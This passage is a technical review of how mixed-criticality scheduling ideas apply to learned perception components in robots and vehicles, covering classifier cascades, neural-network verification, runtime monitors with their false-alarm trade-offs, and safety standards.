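The typical-case plan takes 30 units when its assumption holds and 60 when it fails, while the worst-case plan is guaranteed to finish in 50. If the assumption fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the typical-case plan averages at most $30 + 30p$ units, which is less than 50 when $p$ is below two-thirds. This comparison slightly favors the typical-case plan, because a worst-case plan that adapts after the first stage would finish typical runs in 40 units.

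When an assumption fails in adaptive mixed criticality, the system drops tasks. This model has no other tasks to drop and no deadline, so the system takes twice as long instead. That delay is usually acceptable for a robot waiting on the kerb. With a deadline of 55, however, the quick first option would be unacceptable because its bad case takes 60, even though it passes the safety check.

### What the simulations measured

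Agrawal and colleagues compared the planners on randomly generated problems, 100 for each configuration. Each stage had one conventional and one learned option. The learned option guaranteed no more than the conventional one, but typically yielded two to ten times its own guarantee.

In the first set of results, the computation had five stages and the target ranged from 20% to 90% of the maximum the stages could guarantee. Planning for the worst case took 17% to 78% longer, on average, than planning for the typical case, even though both planners adapted after each stage. In a second set, the number of stages ranged from 5 to 100, and planning for the worst case took 38% to 74% longer.

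A simple rule did nearly as well as the full table. At each stage it picks the safe option with the highest typical value per unit of time. It was at most 14% slower than the optimum in the first set and 10% slower in the second. Picking the safe option with the largest guaranteed value took 2.2 to 5.1 times as long as the optimum in the first set, and it was no safer, since every method used the same check. Scheduling tasks strictly by criticality has a similar weakness.

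The paper describes its evaluation as "brief and somewhat cursory" and very preliminary. It reports averages without confidence intervals and does not yet test real learned components. A more basic limitation is that every option in every run returned exactly its typical value, so the typical-case assumption never failed and the typical-case planner was optimal by construction. The 17% to 78% gain therefore applies when the assumption holds. The simulations do not estimate the loss when it fails. In the worked example, the typical-case plan then did 10 units worse than the worst-case plan.

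The model also leaves out harmful errors, which matter in perception. Its values are never negative, so the worst a component can do is contribute nothing. But a network that reports green at a red light does harm by sending the robot into the road. The paper does acknowledge that the model ignores how one stage can affect the value of the next. For example, a later classifier may be sensitive to how many people an earlier stage found in the image.

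### Cascades that end in a dependable classifier

If nobody can guarantee anything about a network's output, its guaranteed value is zero, and the safety check allows the network only where the later stages could reach the target without it. "I don't know" cascades work on this principle. They are sequences of classifiers, components that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. *IDK Cascades* (2017) proposed adding an extra output, "I don't know", which a classifier returns when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The next classifier in the sequence then takes the same input. The original purpose was to save computing time by using small networks for easy images and large ones only for hard images.

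The last classifier in the sequence must always return a real class, or some inputs may get no answer. It might be a human expert, a conventional program or a large network that the designers consider accurate enough.

Suppose a quick classifier takes 5 time units and returns a class for 60% of inputs, while a dependable one takes 10 and always returns one. Running the quick classifier first, and the dependable one only when the quick one returns no class, takes 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units on average but 15 at worst. As with the two-stage plan, the average is better than running the dependable one alone but the worst case is longer, which matters if there is a deadline.

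Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, work out the best sequence. Let classifier $i$ take time $C_i$ and return a class with probability $P_i$, and assume that the classifiers succeed or fail independently. Running $i$ before its neighbour $j$ is at least as good as the reverse if

$$C_i + (1-P_i)\,C_j \;\le\; C_j + (1-P_j)\,C_i$$

This simplifies to $C_i/P_i \le C_j/P_j$. The best sequence therefore runs the classifiers in increasing order of time divided by success probability and stops at the dependable one.

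A deadline does not change this order, but it may force the designer to leave some classifiers out, because the durations of all the classifiers in the cascade must fit before the deadline. Let $A_k(d)$ be the shortest average time with classifiers $k$ onwards available and $d$ units left. For each classifier, the method compares two averages:

$$\text{skipping } k:\;\; A_{k+1}(d) \qquad\qquad \text{running } k:\;\; C_k + A_{k+1}(d-C_k)\,(1-P_k)$$

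$A_k(d)$ is the smaller of the two. In the paper's example, classifier 1 takes 1 unit and succeeds 40% of the time, classifier 2 takes 3 units and succeeds 90%, and classifier 3 takes 2 units and succeeds 50%. The dependable classifier takes 10 units.

| Deadline | Best cascade | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | dependable only | 10 |
| 11 | 1, dependable | 7 |
| 13 | 2, dependable | 4 |
| 14 | 1, 2, dependable | 3.4 |
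| 16 | 1, 2, 3, dependable | 3.22 |

Three units of slack reduce the average running time from 10 units to 4, and another three reduce it by less than one unit. The cascade reserves 10 units for the dependable classifier at every deadline, although it runs that classifier on at most one input in ten when the deadline is 13 or more.

Independence is a strong assumption. At the other extreme, the stronger of two classifiers recognises every input that the weaker one does, as may happen when both use the same photograph at different resolutions. If the weaker one succeeds on 60% of inputs and the stronger one on 80%, the stronger one's chance of success drops to 50% once the weaker one has failed, because the weaker one has already recognised the easy inputs. The paper gives a separate method for classifiers related in this way.

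The success probabilities can also be wrong. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2023) calculate how much average time a bad estimate can waste, with one quick classifier of duration $C$ and a dependable one of duration $D$. If the system tries a quick classifier that always fails, it takes $1 + C/D$ times as long as necessary. If it skips one that would always have succeeded, it takes $D/C$ times as long as necessary. Both factors equal the golden ratio, about 1.618, when $C/D$ is about 0.618. A designer who can tolerate a factor of 1.618 therefore always has an acceptable choice, however bad the estimate is. With any smaller tolerance, at most one choice is acceptable, so the estimate does not affect the decision.

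### Confident mistakes

These results protect the system against wasted time. They count a classification as successful if the classifier returns any real class, right or wrong. Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) state this explicitly in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, and assume that the designer has set each confidence threshold high enough to keep the share of wrong classes acceptable. They also warn that the data used to estimate a classifier's behaviour may not represent its operating conditions.

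That assumption may not hold for the robot in Tallinn. If its network gave the misread signal a high confidence score, a cascade would have accepted "green" from the first classifier and never run the dependable one.

Baruah and Burns, in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, allow for classifiers that output the wrong class. To tolerate up to $F$ faulty classifiers, the system accepts a class only if $F+1$ classifiers agree on it, and no two of these may share a weakness, such as reliance on the same sensor, that stops one from validating the other. If they disagree, the dependable classifier decides. The system can also choose its next classifier at run time, based on the results so far. This cut the average time from 74 units to 50 in an invented example, but by only 1.1% in a real case study that used microphones, a ground-vibration sensor and a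 camera to detect military vehicles.

The agreement rule is more relevant here than the time saved, and it catches some confident mistakes. But the designer has to choose $F$ and list in advance which classifiers can fail together. For example, one bright advertisement next to a traffic light could mislead two separate cameras. The method also assumes that the dependable classifier either has no faults or handles its own.

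### Four premises for carrying the results over

The argument for applying mixed-criticality results to AI systems needs four premises:

1. The system can observe that a typical-case estimate has failed, early enough to act.
2. A guaranteed bound exists for whatever the system relies on after the switch.
3. Shedding or degrading other functions frees what the fallback needs.
4. The fallback works in the state that it inherits.

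If all four conditions hold and the designer has kept enough in reserve, the essential functions keep working through the mode change. Scheduling can meet all four because a timer detects the overrun, code analysis provides the bound, dropping tasks frees processor time, and the overrunning job carries over only its own half-finished work.

None of this comes automatically with a learned component. No equivalent of the timer detects a wrong answer, and the robot may already be in the road when a fallback takes over. Freeing resources is also less useful. When a vision network misreads a light, the robot lacks correct information, and stopping its other programs frees only processor time and battery power. These help only if something can use them to produce a better answer, as the slow option does in the two-stage example and a larger classifier does at the end of a cascade.

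A guaranteed bound for the fallback is an even more basic requirement. Without one, a system that switches promptly and with ample resources still only replaces one typical-case estimate with another.

### Who can supply a guaranteed bound

In 2020, Agrawal, Baruah and Burns called for tools to find lower bounds on the value of a learned component's output, as existing tools find upper bounds on execution time. They conceded that this was a lot to ask of the field but saw no other way to use such components safely. In 2023, Agrawal and Baruah took a different approach with two new co-authors. They wrote that most widely used learned components cannot offer guarantees at the level of assurance that safety-critical systems need. They treat a network's output as a prediction that may be completely wrong, and rely on a conventional component behind it for the guarantee.

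The tools that the 2020 paper called for partly exist. A neural-network verifier takes a network and a property of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set", and tries to prove or refute it. The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If an input lies between 0 and 1 and a neuron doubles it, the result lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are sound but can be very loose. Suppose two neurons each copy that input and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but a method that treats the two ranges separately can only conclude that it lies between −1 and 1. More precise methods track how neurons depend on each other, which takes more computation. Response-time analysis has the same trade-off between precision and computation.

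Researchers compare these verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next round, in Lisbon, again compared tools for speed and scalability. In both rounds, the tools received the properties to prove in a standard file format.

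Somebody therefore has to write the property first, and for many AI systems this is a bigger obstacle than the speed of the tools. For a controller with a few numerical inputs, an engineer can state that it must brake whenever the measured distance is under a metre, and a verifier can check every such case. For the traffic light, the property would have to cover every image that contains a red signal, and nobody knows how to describe that set in terms of pixels. The usual substitute is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image do not change the answer. A proof of local robustness for a daytime photograph guarantees the same answer only for nearly identical images, so it does not cover a lit panel at night, which changes far more of the picture.

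Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for such systems, partly because specifications are missing and partly because the methods scale poorly. At the time, the verifiers they reviewed could handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs. The competitions are relevant to scale but do not supply the missing specifications.

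Their proposal is to aim for statistical guarantees. The quantity to bound is the probability that the network is wrong on a random input:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \ne f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer, $f(x)$ is the correct one, and the operational profile $O_p(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ comes up in use. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise.

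We can use standard statistics to estimate how much testing a bound on $G$ would require. If a component completes $n$ independent trials without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error probability is below about $3/n$. A million error-free crossings would therefore support a bound of about three errors per million, provided that future crossings come from the same mix of streets, hours and weather.

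That proviso makes the statistical guarantee a well-founded typical-case estimate. It holds under the conditions described by the operational profile, but a guaranteed bound is needed most when the robot is outside those conditions. Execution-time bounds are also only estimates, and Vestal asked only for greater confidence at higher levels of criticality, so a bound based on a broader profile and stricter testing could serve as one of his higher estimates. But an engineer who traces the paths through a program can reason about runs that no test has produced, while sampling provides no such reasoning about a kind of junction that was never in the sample.

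For perception, the guaranteed bound therefore has to come mainly from the fallback. This is a problem for cascades, which need a dependable classifier for the same question the network answers. Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning because they cannot program the function by hand. If a conventional program could read traffic lights dependably, the robot would hardly need the network.

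The solution is for the fallback to answer an easier question. The stopping routine, for example, doesn't have to identify an object to brake for it, so its calculated stopping distance holds whatever the object is. Similarly, the last classifier in Baruah and colleagues' 2022 paper may return "unclassifiable", and a robot on the kerb can treat every unclassifiable signal as red. That rule requires no recognition and is safe as long as waiting is harmless. It no longer guarantees safety when the robot is halfway across the road, because waiting there is not harmless. Whether a guaranteed bound exists therefore depends on where the robot is when its network fails, as well as on the network.

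## Detecting that a learned component has left its assumed range

A timer detects every overrun without false alarms, but a monitor for wrong answers has to rely on indirect evidence. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) points out that engineers may be unable to observe a learned component's performance directly and may have to infer it from the behaviour of the whole system.

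Missed objects are especially hard to catch. If a detector misses a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, it outputs nothing about that person, and the planning software has no sign that anything is wrong. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for laser-based object detection, calls such failures silent.

A monitor for a learned component has to detect errors indirectly, by measuring something that tends to accompany them, such as how unusual an image looks or how fast a vehicle is approaching. Because these measurements are only loosely correlated with errors, the monitor will miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and it may need several observations to determine whether an error has occurred.

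### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, on the reasonable theory that a network is more likely to be wrong about them. A network can still handle an unfamiliar input correctly or make an error on a familiar one.

A network can be wrong about a familiar input because of how it was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example in which developers choose the training settings that produce the best overall score, but the resulting model has not learned a particular traffic sign. If the training images included that sign, comparing a new picture of it with them would reveal nothing unusual.

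However, networks often still work on unfamiliar inputs, so a novelty detector can raise false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) changed the sizes of the blocks a robot arm had to stack and the starting position of a rope it had to fold, and the robots sometimes succeeded anyway. One existing novelty detector they tested raised an alarm on 76% of all successful runs.

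Correct outputs can also be dangerous, and a monitor that only checks for mistakes would miss them. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping network that accurately measures the distance to lane markings that are no longer valid, so the car drifts into the next lane. They also imagine a collision-avoidance system that has learned to bank left, which is often a good choice. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right.

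Each condition Starship blamed in Tallinn is common in cities. Only the combination may have been rare, so it is unclear whether a novelty detector would have flagged the image.

### What each kind of monitor can miss

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, how familiar the input is, or how the model behaves. It applies this scheme to a network that finds the runway during landing. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) also includes monitors that check the state of the whole vehicle.

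Operating conditions are the easiest to check. Designers set limits on things the robot can measure, such as light level, rain or location, and ordinary code compares the readings with those limits. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) proposes that every learned component come with such a list of assumptions and output "unknown" or a degraded status when one fails, instead of passing on a doubtful answer. This works only for assumptions that somebody thought to list. For example, a light sensor can detect that it is night but would miss a bright panel next to a traffic light.

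Tests for unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch cases the designers did not list. A typical test records the network's internal features (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for all the training images, fits a probability distribution to them, and scores each new image by how improbable its features are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that having unusual features is different from being an unusual input. A network learns features that help with its training task, and these may not distinguish a new kind of object from familiar ones. The best way to measure distance between features also depends on which new kinds of input will appear, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The paper concludes that tuning cannot remove some of these detectors' errors.

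Other monitors use the model's own uncertainty. Römer and colleagues repeatedly sample a robot's next movements from its control network and measure their entropy, or how evenly the samples spread over different options. Measuring the distance between samples would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans without being in trouble. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) instead compares the outputs of different perception models and treats disagreement as a warning, although its initial evaluation was only qualitative. Both approaches miss confident mistakes, and comparing models also misses mistakes the models share.

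*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a landing network's internal representation contains the content needed for a sound prediction. This monitor would complement the input and output checks that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already identifies.

Checks against physics don't require knowing what the network has learned. Time to collision, for instance, is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, so a bus 6 metres away and approaching at 3 metres per second is 2 seconds away. A second sensor can provide a similar check by measuring the same quantity in another way. But these checks cover only what physics constrains or another sensor can measure, and a distance sensor can't read the colour of a traffic light. If the positions and speeds come from the same perception software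 being monitored, they also contain its errors.

Finally, a monitor can watch outcomes, such as whether an aircraft is still on the runway or a robot has stopped in a dangerous place. This detects problems whatever their cause, including the accurate but dangerous outputs that Smith and colleagues describe. However, it detects an error only after the error has had its effect, such as when the robot is already in the road on a red light. Predicting the outcome a few seconds ahead gives more time to respond but reintroduces uncertainty.

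### How well monitors perform

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested several monitors on VAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. They used 5,119 frames of recorded driving and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit another road user whom the driver had avoided. VAD failed in 31% of frames.

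The researchers scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, which is 0.5 for guessing. A monitor based on the unfamiliarity of the front-camera features scored 0.500, and one based on the unfamiliarity of VAD's bird's-eye-view features scored 0.526, so unfamiliarity barely predicted failure. A small network given only the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.900. Adding VAD's internal planning features did not improve the score (0.890).

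The 0.900 is partly circular, because the definition of failure depends on the planned path, which the monitor sees. The score fell to 0.703 when the task was to predict whether the path would come within a metre of another road user, whose position the monitor did not see. The result for novelty did not hold on a different network that draws maps of lanes, where the best novelty score reached 0.729. The test used recordings, so no vehicle drove the planned paths.

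In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) ran Baidu's Apollo, a complete driving system, in simulation with its own perception. They simulated other vehicles cutting in on a highway and the car crossing an intersection without a protected turn. Of the 277 test scenarios, 117 ended in a collision. Each monitor had to warn of any collision in the next three seconds, and they set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 1% or 5% of safe frames. The table shows the percentage of dangerous frames that each monitor caught.

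| Monitor | Highway, 1% setting | Highway, 5% setting | Intersection, 1% setting | Intersection, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.0 | 23.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| Safe-distance rules (RSS) | 10.8 | 31.8 | 10.3 | 26.9 |
| Unfamiliar images (SelfOracle) | 8.3 | 30.6 | 23.5 | 52.5 |
| Learned monitor (FusionMonitor) | 17.6 | 47.0 | 54.3 | 76.3 |

FusionMonitor reads the last ten frames of messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. It had an advantage because it was trained on collisions in the same two kinds of traffic. The physics checks did poorly partly because safe and dangerous situations can look alike until another car begins to cut in, and partly because the checks relied on Apollo's own estimates of other vehicles' positions. Even the best monitor missed most dangerous frames on the highway, but it did better when judged on whole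 scenarios. At the 1% setting, it gave at least three warnings in a row before 33% of highway collisions and 83% of intersection collisions.

Those monitors only issued warnings, but the one in *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) can take over from the driving network. It projects the paths of all nearby vehicles and pedestrians three seconds ahead, treats red lights and stop signs as obstacles, and hands control to a rule-based driver when it predicts trouble. The researchers tested it with three driving networks on 240 simulated routes. On average, the monitor took over before 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary.

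On the 220 shorter routes, Argus cut both collisions and stop-signal violations by 51%. Wang and colleagues then replaced its camera-based view with the simulator's exact record of the car's surroundings. This eliminated stop-signal violations, so the ones Argus had failed to prevent were all due to errors in its perception. Collisions fell by only 57%, although the monitor now took over before 97% of violations. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had some other cause, such as a takeover that came too late or a fallback that could not avoid the crash.

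### Why most alarms are false

Test sets contain far more failures than normal operation does. In the Argus study, the driving networks collided 8 to 11 times per kilometre on the shorter routes without Argus, so a takeover was likely to be necessary. If the same monitor ran on a system that rarely fails, a much larger share of its takeovers would be unnecessary.

Suppose that 1 crossing in 10,000 lies outside the robot's envelope, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 crossings, it will raise on average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), or about 105 false alarms for each true one. Catching every crossing outside the envelope would only lower the ratio to about 100 to one, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would lower it to about one to one.

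In FusionMonitor's published results for the intersection, 79% of alarms at the 1% setting were correct, but 8.7% of the test frames came just before a collision. If that share were only one in 10,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce roughly 250 false alarms for every true one.

Frequent false alarms change what the conservative mode is for. Burns and Davis could treat the switch as a very rare event, but a robot with the monitor in the example would switch at about one crossing in a hundred, nearly always unnecessarily, and its operators might well turn the monitor off. A mild first response makes false alarms less disruptive. Cofer's system for a taxiing aircraft can order it to slow down before ordering it to halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network's estimate time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

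Designers can also require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If each wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary crossings and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same crossing only 0.01% of the time. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a dark, cluttered scene can cause both to err. Römer and colleagues combined their novelty and entropy scores on five robot tasks, two of them with real robots. Requiring both scores to be high caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes, while requiring only one caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Even with the stricter rule, a robot that fails once in 100 runs would raise about 38 false alarms for each true one.

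Some methods, such as the conformal prediction used by Römer and colleagues, can guarantee a low rate of false alarms. They set the alarm threshold from a sample of successful runs so that a new successful run of the same kind has at most a chosen probability of triggering an alarm. They do not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that, without examples of failure or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions, its calibration cannot ensure that the monitor catches failures or stays quiet when the robot succeeds in those conditions. Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. With the standard method, $n$ successful runs support a bound of $1/(n+1)$ at best, so a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 runs.

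### Accumulating evidence over time

A single image may be too ambiguous to justify an alarm, but a series of slightly suspicious images can be strong evidence. The standard method for using such a series is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. Let $x_t$ be the monitor's score at step $t$. Let $p_0$ be the probability distribution of the scores inside the envelope and $p_1$ their distribution outside it. CUSUM keeps a running total:

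$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

The logarithm is positive when the score is more typical of conditions outside the envelope and negative when it is more typical of conditions inside. While the system is inside the envelope, the total keeps falling back to zero. After it leaves, the total tends to climb, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

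The average climb per step outside the envelope is $D$, the information that each observation carries, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If the observations are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ steps. A designer who can accept one false alarm every $N$ steps therefore sets $h = \ln N$, and the average delay before a true alarm is roughly

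$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln N}{D}$$

Suppose the score averages 0 inside the envelope and 1 outside it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Each step then adds $x_t - 0.5$ to the total, and $D$ is 0.5 nats. For one false alarm per million steps, the threshold is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$, and the delay is 13.8/0.5, or about 28 steps. A monitor that tested each score separately would need a threshold of 4.75 for the same false-alarm rate, and scores outside the envelope exceed that threshold only about once in 11,000 steps.

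Because of the logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. Allowing one every 10,000 steps instead of one every million shortens the delay only from 28 steps to 18. A better signal helps much more. At 2 nats per step, the delay would be 7 steps even with one false alarm per million steps.

Whether 28 steps is fast enough depends on the vehicle. At ten images per second, 28 steps take 2.8 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 4 metres in that time. That is acceptable if night is falling gradually, but too slow if the robot misreads a signal as it leaves the kerb. The full switch also takes longer than detection alone.

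The formula is also optimistic for images. Successive frames of the same junction are nearly identical, so 28 of them may contain little more information than one, and a harmless oddity that stays in view can push the total steadily upwards. The designer must also know roughly how scores behave outside the envelope. If they behave the same inside and outside it, as they may when the component is confidently wrong, then $D$ is zero and waiting for more frames does not help.

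Cheng and colleagues tested a simpler rule that requires several warnings in a row, and their results show the same trade-off. At the 5% setting, the detector of unfamiliar images warned of 97% of highway collisions when one warning was enough, but only 12% when ten in a row were required. FusionMonitor's rate fell from 81% to 35%. This rule is harsher than CUSUM because a single quiet frame cancels all the earlier evidence, whereas in CUSUM it only lowers the total.

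Römer and colleagues compared ways of adding up scores. Judging each step alone wrongly flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up all scores since the start of a run was more accurate but slow to give a warning, and it worked largely because failed runs last longer and so collect higher totals. Summing only the most recent scores gave earlier warnings. Römer and colleagues did not test CUSUM, which returns to zero and so also limits the influence of old evidence. *TRIM* similarly reports that a monitor following a detector's internal activity across frames works better than an otherwise identical one that uses one frame at a time.

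### Assurance and independence of the monitor

*How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) summarises what the current avionics standard, DO-178C, requires of a monitor that protects people. The monitor needs the assurance level that matches the worst failure of the function it monitors. It must detect the intended faults under all necessary conditions, so engineers first have to work out which faults can occur. The failure it is meant to detect must not also disable the monitor or the protection it triggers. For example, a monitor for late tasks should run in a separate partition, a protected share of the computer, so that whatever blocks the tasks can't also block the monitor.

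Meeting these requirements can make the monitored component easier to certify. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, a monitor certified at the highest level can allow a lower level for the component it monitors, as long as an effective corrective action exists. For AI, this would let developers prove less about a large network and more about a smaller monitor.

It is hard to show that a learned monitor meets the required assurance level. Under DO-178C, engineers are expected to show that software implements its requirements and does nothing else, and Cofer notes that nobody can trace the code of a learned component back to requirements in this way. This also applies when the component is a monitor. FusionMonitor has only about 35,000 parameters, which may be few enough for a neural-network verifier, but somebody would first have to specify, in terms of the monitor's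 inputs, when a collision is coming. Bensalem and colleagues add that makers of critical software can at least argue that a program might be perfect, whereas failures of learned models are too easy to find for that claim to be believable.

Covering the intended faults is no easier. Cheng and colleagues set aside the collisions that FusionMonitor had missed, searched further simulations for its errors, and retrained it on the results. At the 1% setting, the retrained monitor caught 13.9% of the dangerous frames in the missed collisions on the highway, up from 1.7%, and 11.5% at the intersection, up from 6.3%. It still missed more than 85% of these frames in both cases.

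A monitor's independence from the network it watches depends on its inputs. Römer and colleagues' novelty detector reuses the network's image-processing layers. This lets it learn from as few as ten successful runs, but if those layers fail to detect an object, the monitor cannot detect it either. Argus has its own perception network, but it also depends on cameras, so the same glare or darkness may impair it. Advani and colleagues' monitors gained nothing from access to VAD's internal features, so a designer may be able to build the monitor outside the network without losing accuracy. Their best monitor still used VAD's planned path, however, so it was only partly independent.

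These objections apply to learned monitors at the highest levels of assurance. For a less critical function, a learned monitor with good test results might be enough. Conventional monitors also have limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found run-time monitoring meets only some of the objectives and no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

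Cofer's taxiing aircraft comes closer to what the standard requires. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Conventional software estimates the same distance from satellite positioning, line detection in the images, and accelerometers, and uses whichever estimate is most reliable at the moment. Software that the developers generated from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness, selects the monitor and orders the aircraft to slow or halt. To test the arrangement, they trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

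Cofer's slides give no error rates. The monitors are not fully separate, since the line detector also depends on images and corrects the satellite-based position, which can supply the starting point for the accelerometers. The design works because several kinds of sensor can measure distance from a centreline. Cofer asks whether engineers can generally define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

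A robot's own sensors probably can't provide an independent check of a traffic light's state. A radio message from the signal could, but only at junctions that transmit one. Elsewhere, the monitor has to check something easier, such as whether anything is moving towards the crossing, which a distance sensor and simple code can detect. A learned monitor can still be useful as an additional trigger. If either check can start the switch to conservative mode, the conventional protection remains in place when the learned monitor misses a problem, and a false alarm while the robot is still on the kerb only reduces service.

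## Choosing what to drop, what to degrade and what to keep

Monitors for learned components raise many false alarms, so a robot that relies on one will often give up service unnecessarily, and the choice of what to give up affects its everyday work. The standard scheduling model drops all low-criticality tasks at the first overrun and never brings them back. Burns and Baruah, in *Towards A More Practical Model for Mixed Criticality Systems*, report that systems engineers objected to this at conference tutorials and workshops. They wanted low-criticality tasks to keep making some progress, as long as those tasks did not interfere with the critical ones.

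A low-criticality function can still be valuable. On a delivery robot, the software that recognises the customer's door may need little assurance because a mistake harms nobody, but the robot can't make deliveries without it.

### Assurance levels do not rank importance

Esper and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that the model uses criticality to decide which tasks stop, while the safety standards do not use assurance levels that way. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers rate a hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it. Together, these ratings give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development. One function can get an A and another a D, even though they are equally important and their failures are equally severe and equally hard to control, because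 the first failure can happen only in a much rarer situation.

Rare situations are also the ones likely to trigger a conservative mode. Suppose a robot has a routine for getting off a railway crossing when the barriers come down. The robot seldom uses such crossings, so the routine might get a low level. If the robot's monitor raises an alarm on a crossing, a rule that drops tasks by level would stop the routine when the robot needs it.

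The other complaint is about isolation between functions. IEC 61508 requires developers to treat all the safety software on a computer as having the highest safety integrity level present, unless they can show that functions of different levels are independent in memory and timing, or that they control any violation of that independence. In the two-mode scheme, an overrun in one function stops another, and a critical task's response time depends on how the scheduler treats less critical ones. Esper and colleagues see a high risk that a certification authority would find this isolation too weak, and they recommend suspending only non-critical tasks.

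The word "criticality" has caused confusion since the field's early years. Graydon and Bate found in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* that researchers used it to mean integrity level, importance or confidence. *An industrial view on the common academic understanding of mixed-criticality systems* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2018) later extended the comparison between the scheduling models and the standards.

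### Separate labels for criticality and importance

Burns and Davis reply that the model does not require a system to drop everything after a minor overrun. To verify the system, the designer must prove a bound on the interference from low-criticality tasks, but can preserve as much of those tasks' service as possible within that bound.

Bletsas, Awan and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, accept that the model conflates a task's importance with its criticality, and they label the two separately. Importance determines whether a task stays after the switch, and criticality determines how cautiously engineers estimate its execution time. The response-time formulas barely change, except that their sums now separate tasks by importance instead of criticality.

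A task can therefore have low criticality and high importance. Bletsas and colleagues suggest using the same time estimate for such a task in both modes. The scheduler can cut off the rare job that exceeds the estimate, and the next job runs as usual. If losing even one job would be unacceptable, the designer should have given the task high criticality. In the model, new tasks can also start at the switch, for example to replace those that stopped.

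They reply to the objection about isolation that certification authorities expect developers to identify and mitigate interference, but don't require them to eliminate it. This answers the general objection, but a developer who wants to suspend a safety function would still have to show that losing it is acceptable. Some experimental evidence supports separating the two labels. *A practical degradation model for mixed-criticality systems* (Sundar and Easwaran, 2019) presents a method that chooses which tasks to degrade regardless of criticality. On an automotive testbed, the method kept degradation in one application from affecting others.

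Relabelling tasks does not add processor capacity, however. In the earlier example, low-criticality task A needs 2 units of time every 5, while high-criticality task B typically needs 2 every 10 but can need up to 7. Even if the designer marks A as important, the processor cannot give it full service when B needs all 7 units.

### Seven ways to preserve some service

Burns and Davis list seven techniques for reducing low-criticality work without abandoning all of it at once. A delivery robot might use them as follows:

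1. **Let started jobs finish.** The robot finishes compressing the current image but does not start another.
2. **Lower some tasks' priority.** It updates its map only when no critical task is waiting.
3. **Lengthen periods and deadlines.** It reports its position every ten seconds instead of every second.
4. **Guarantee some jobs out of every few.** It processes at least one camera frame in four.
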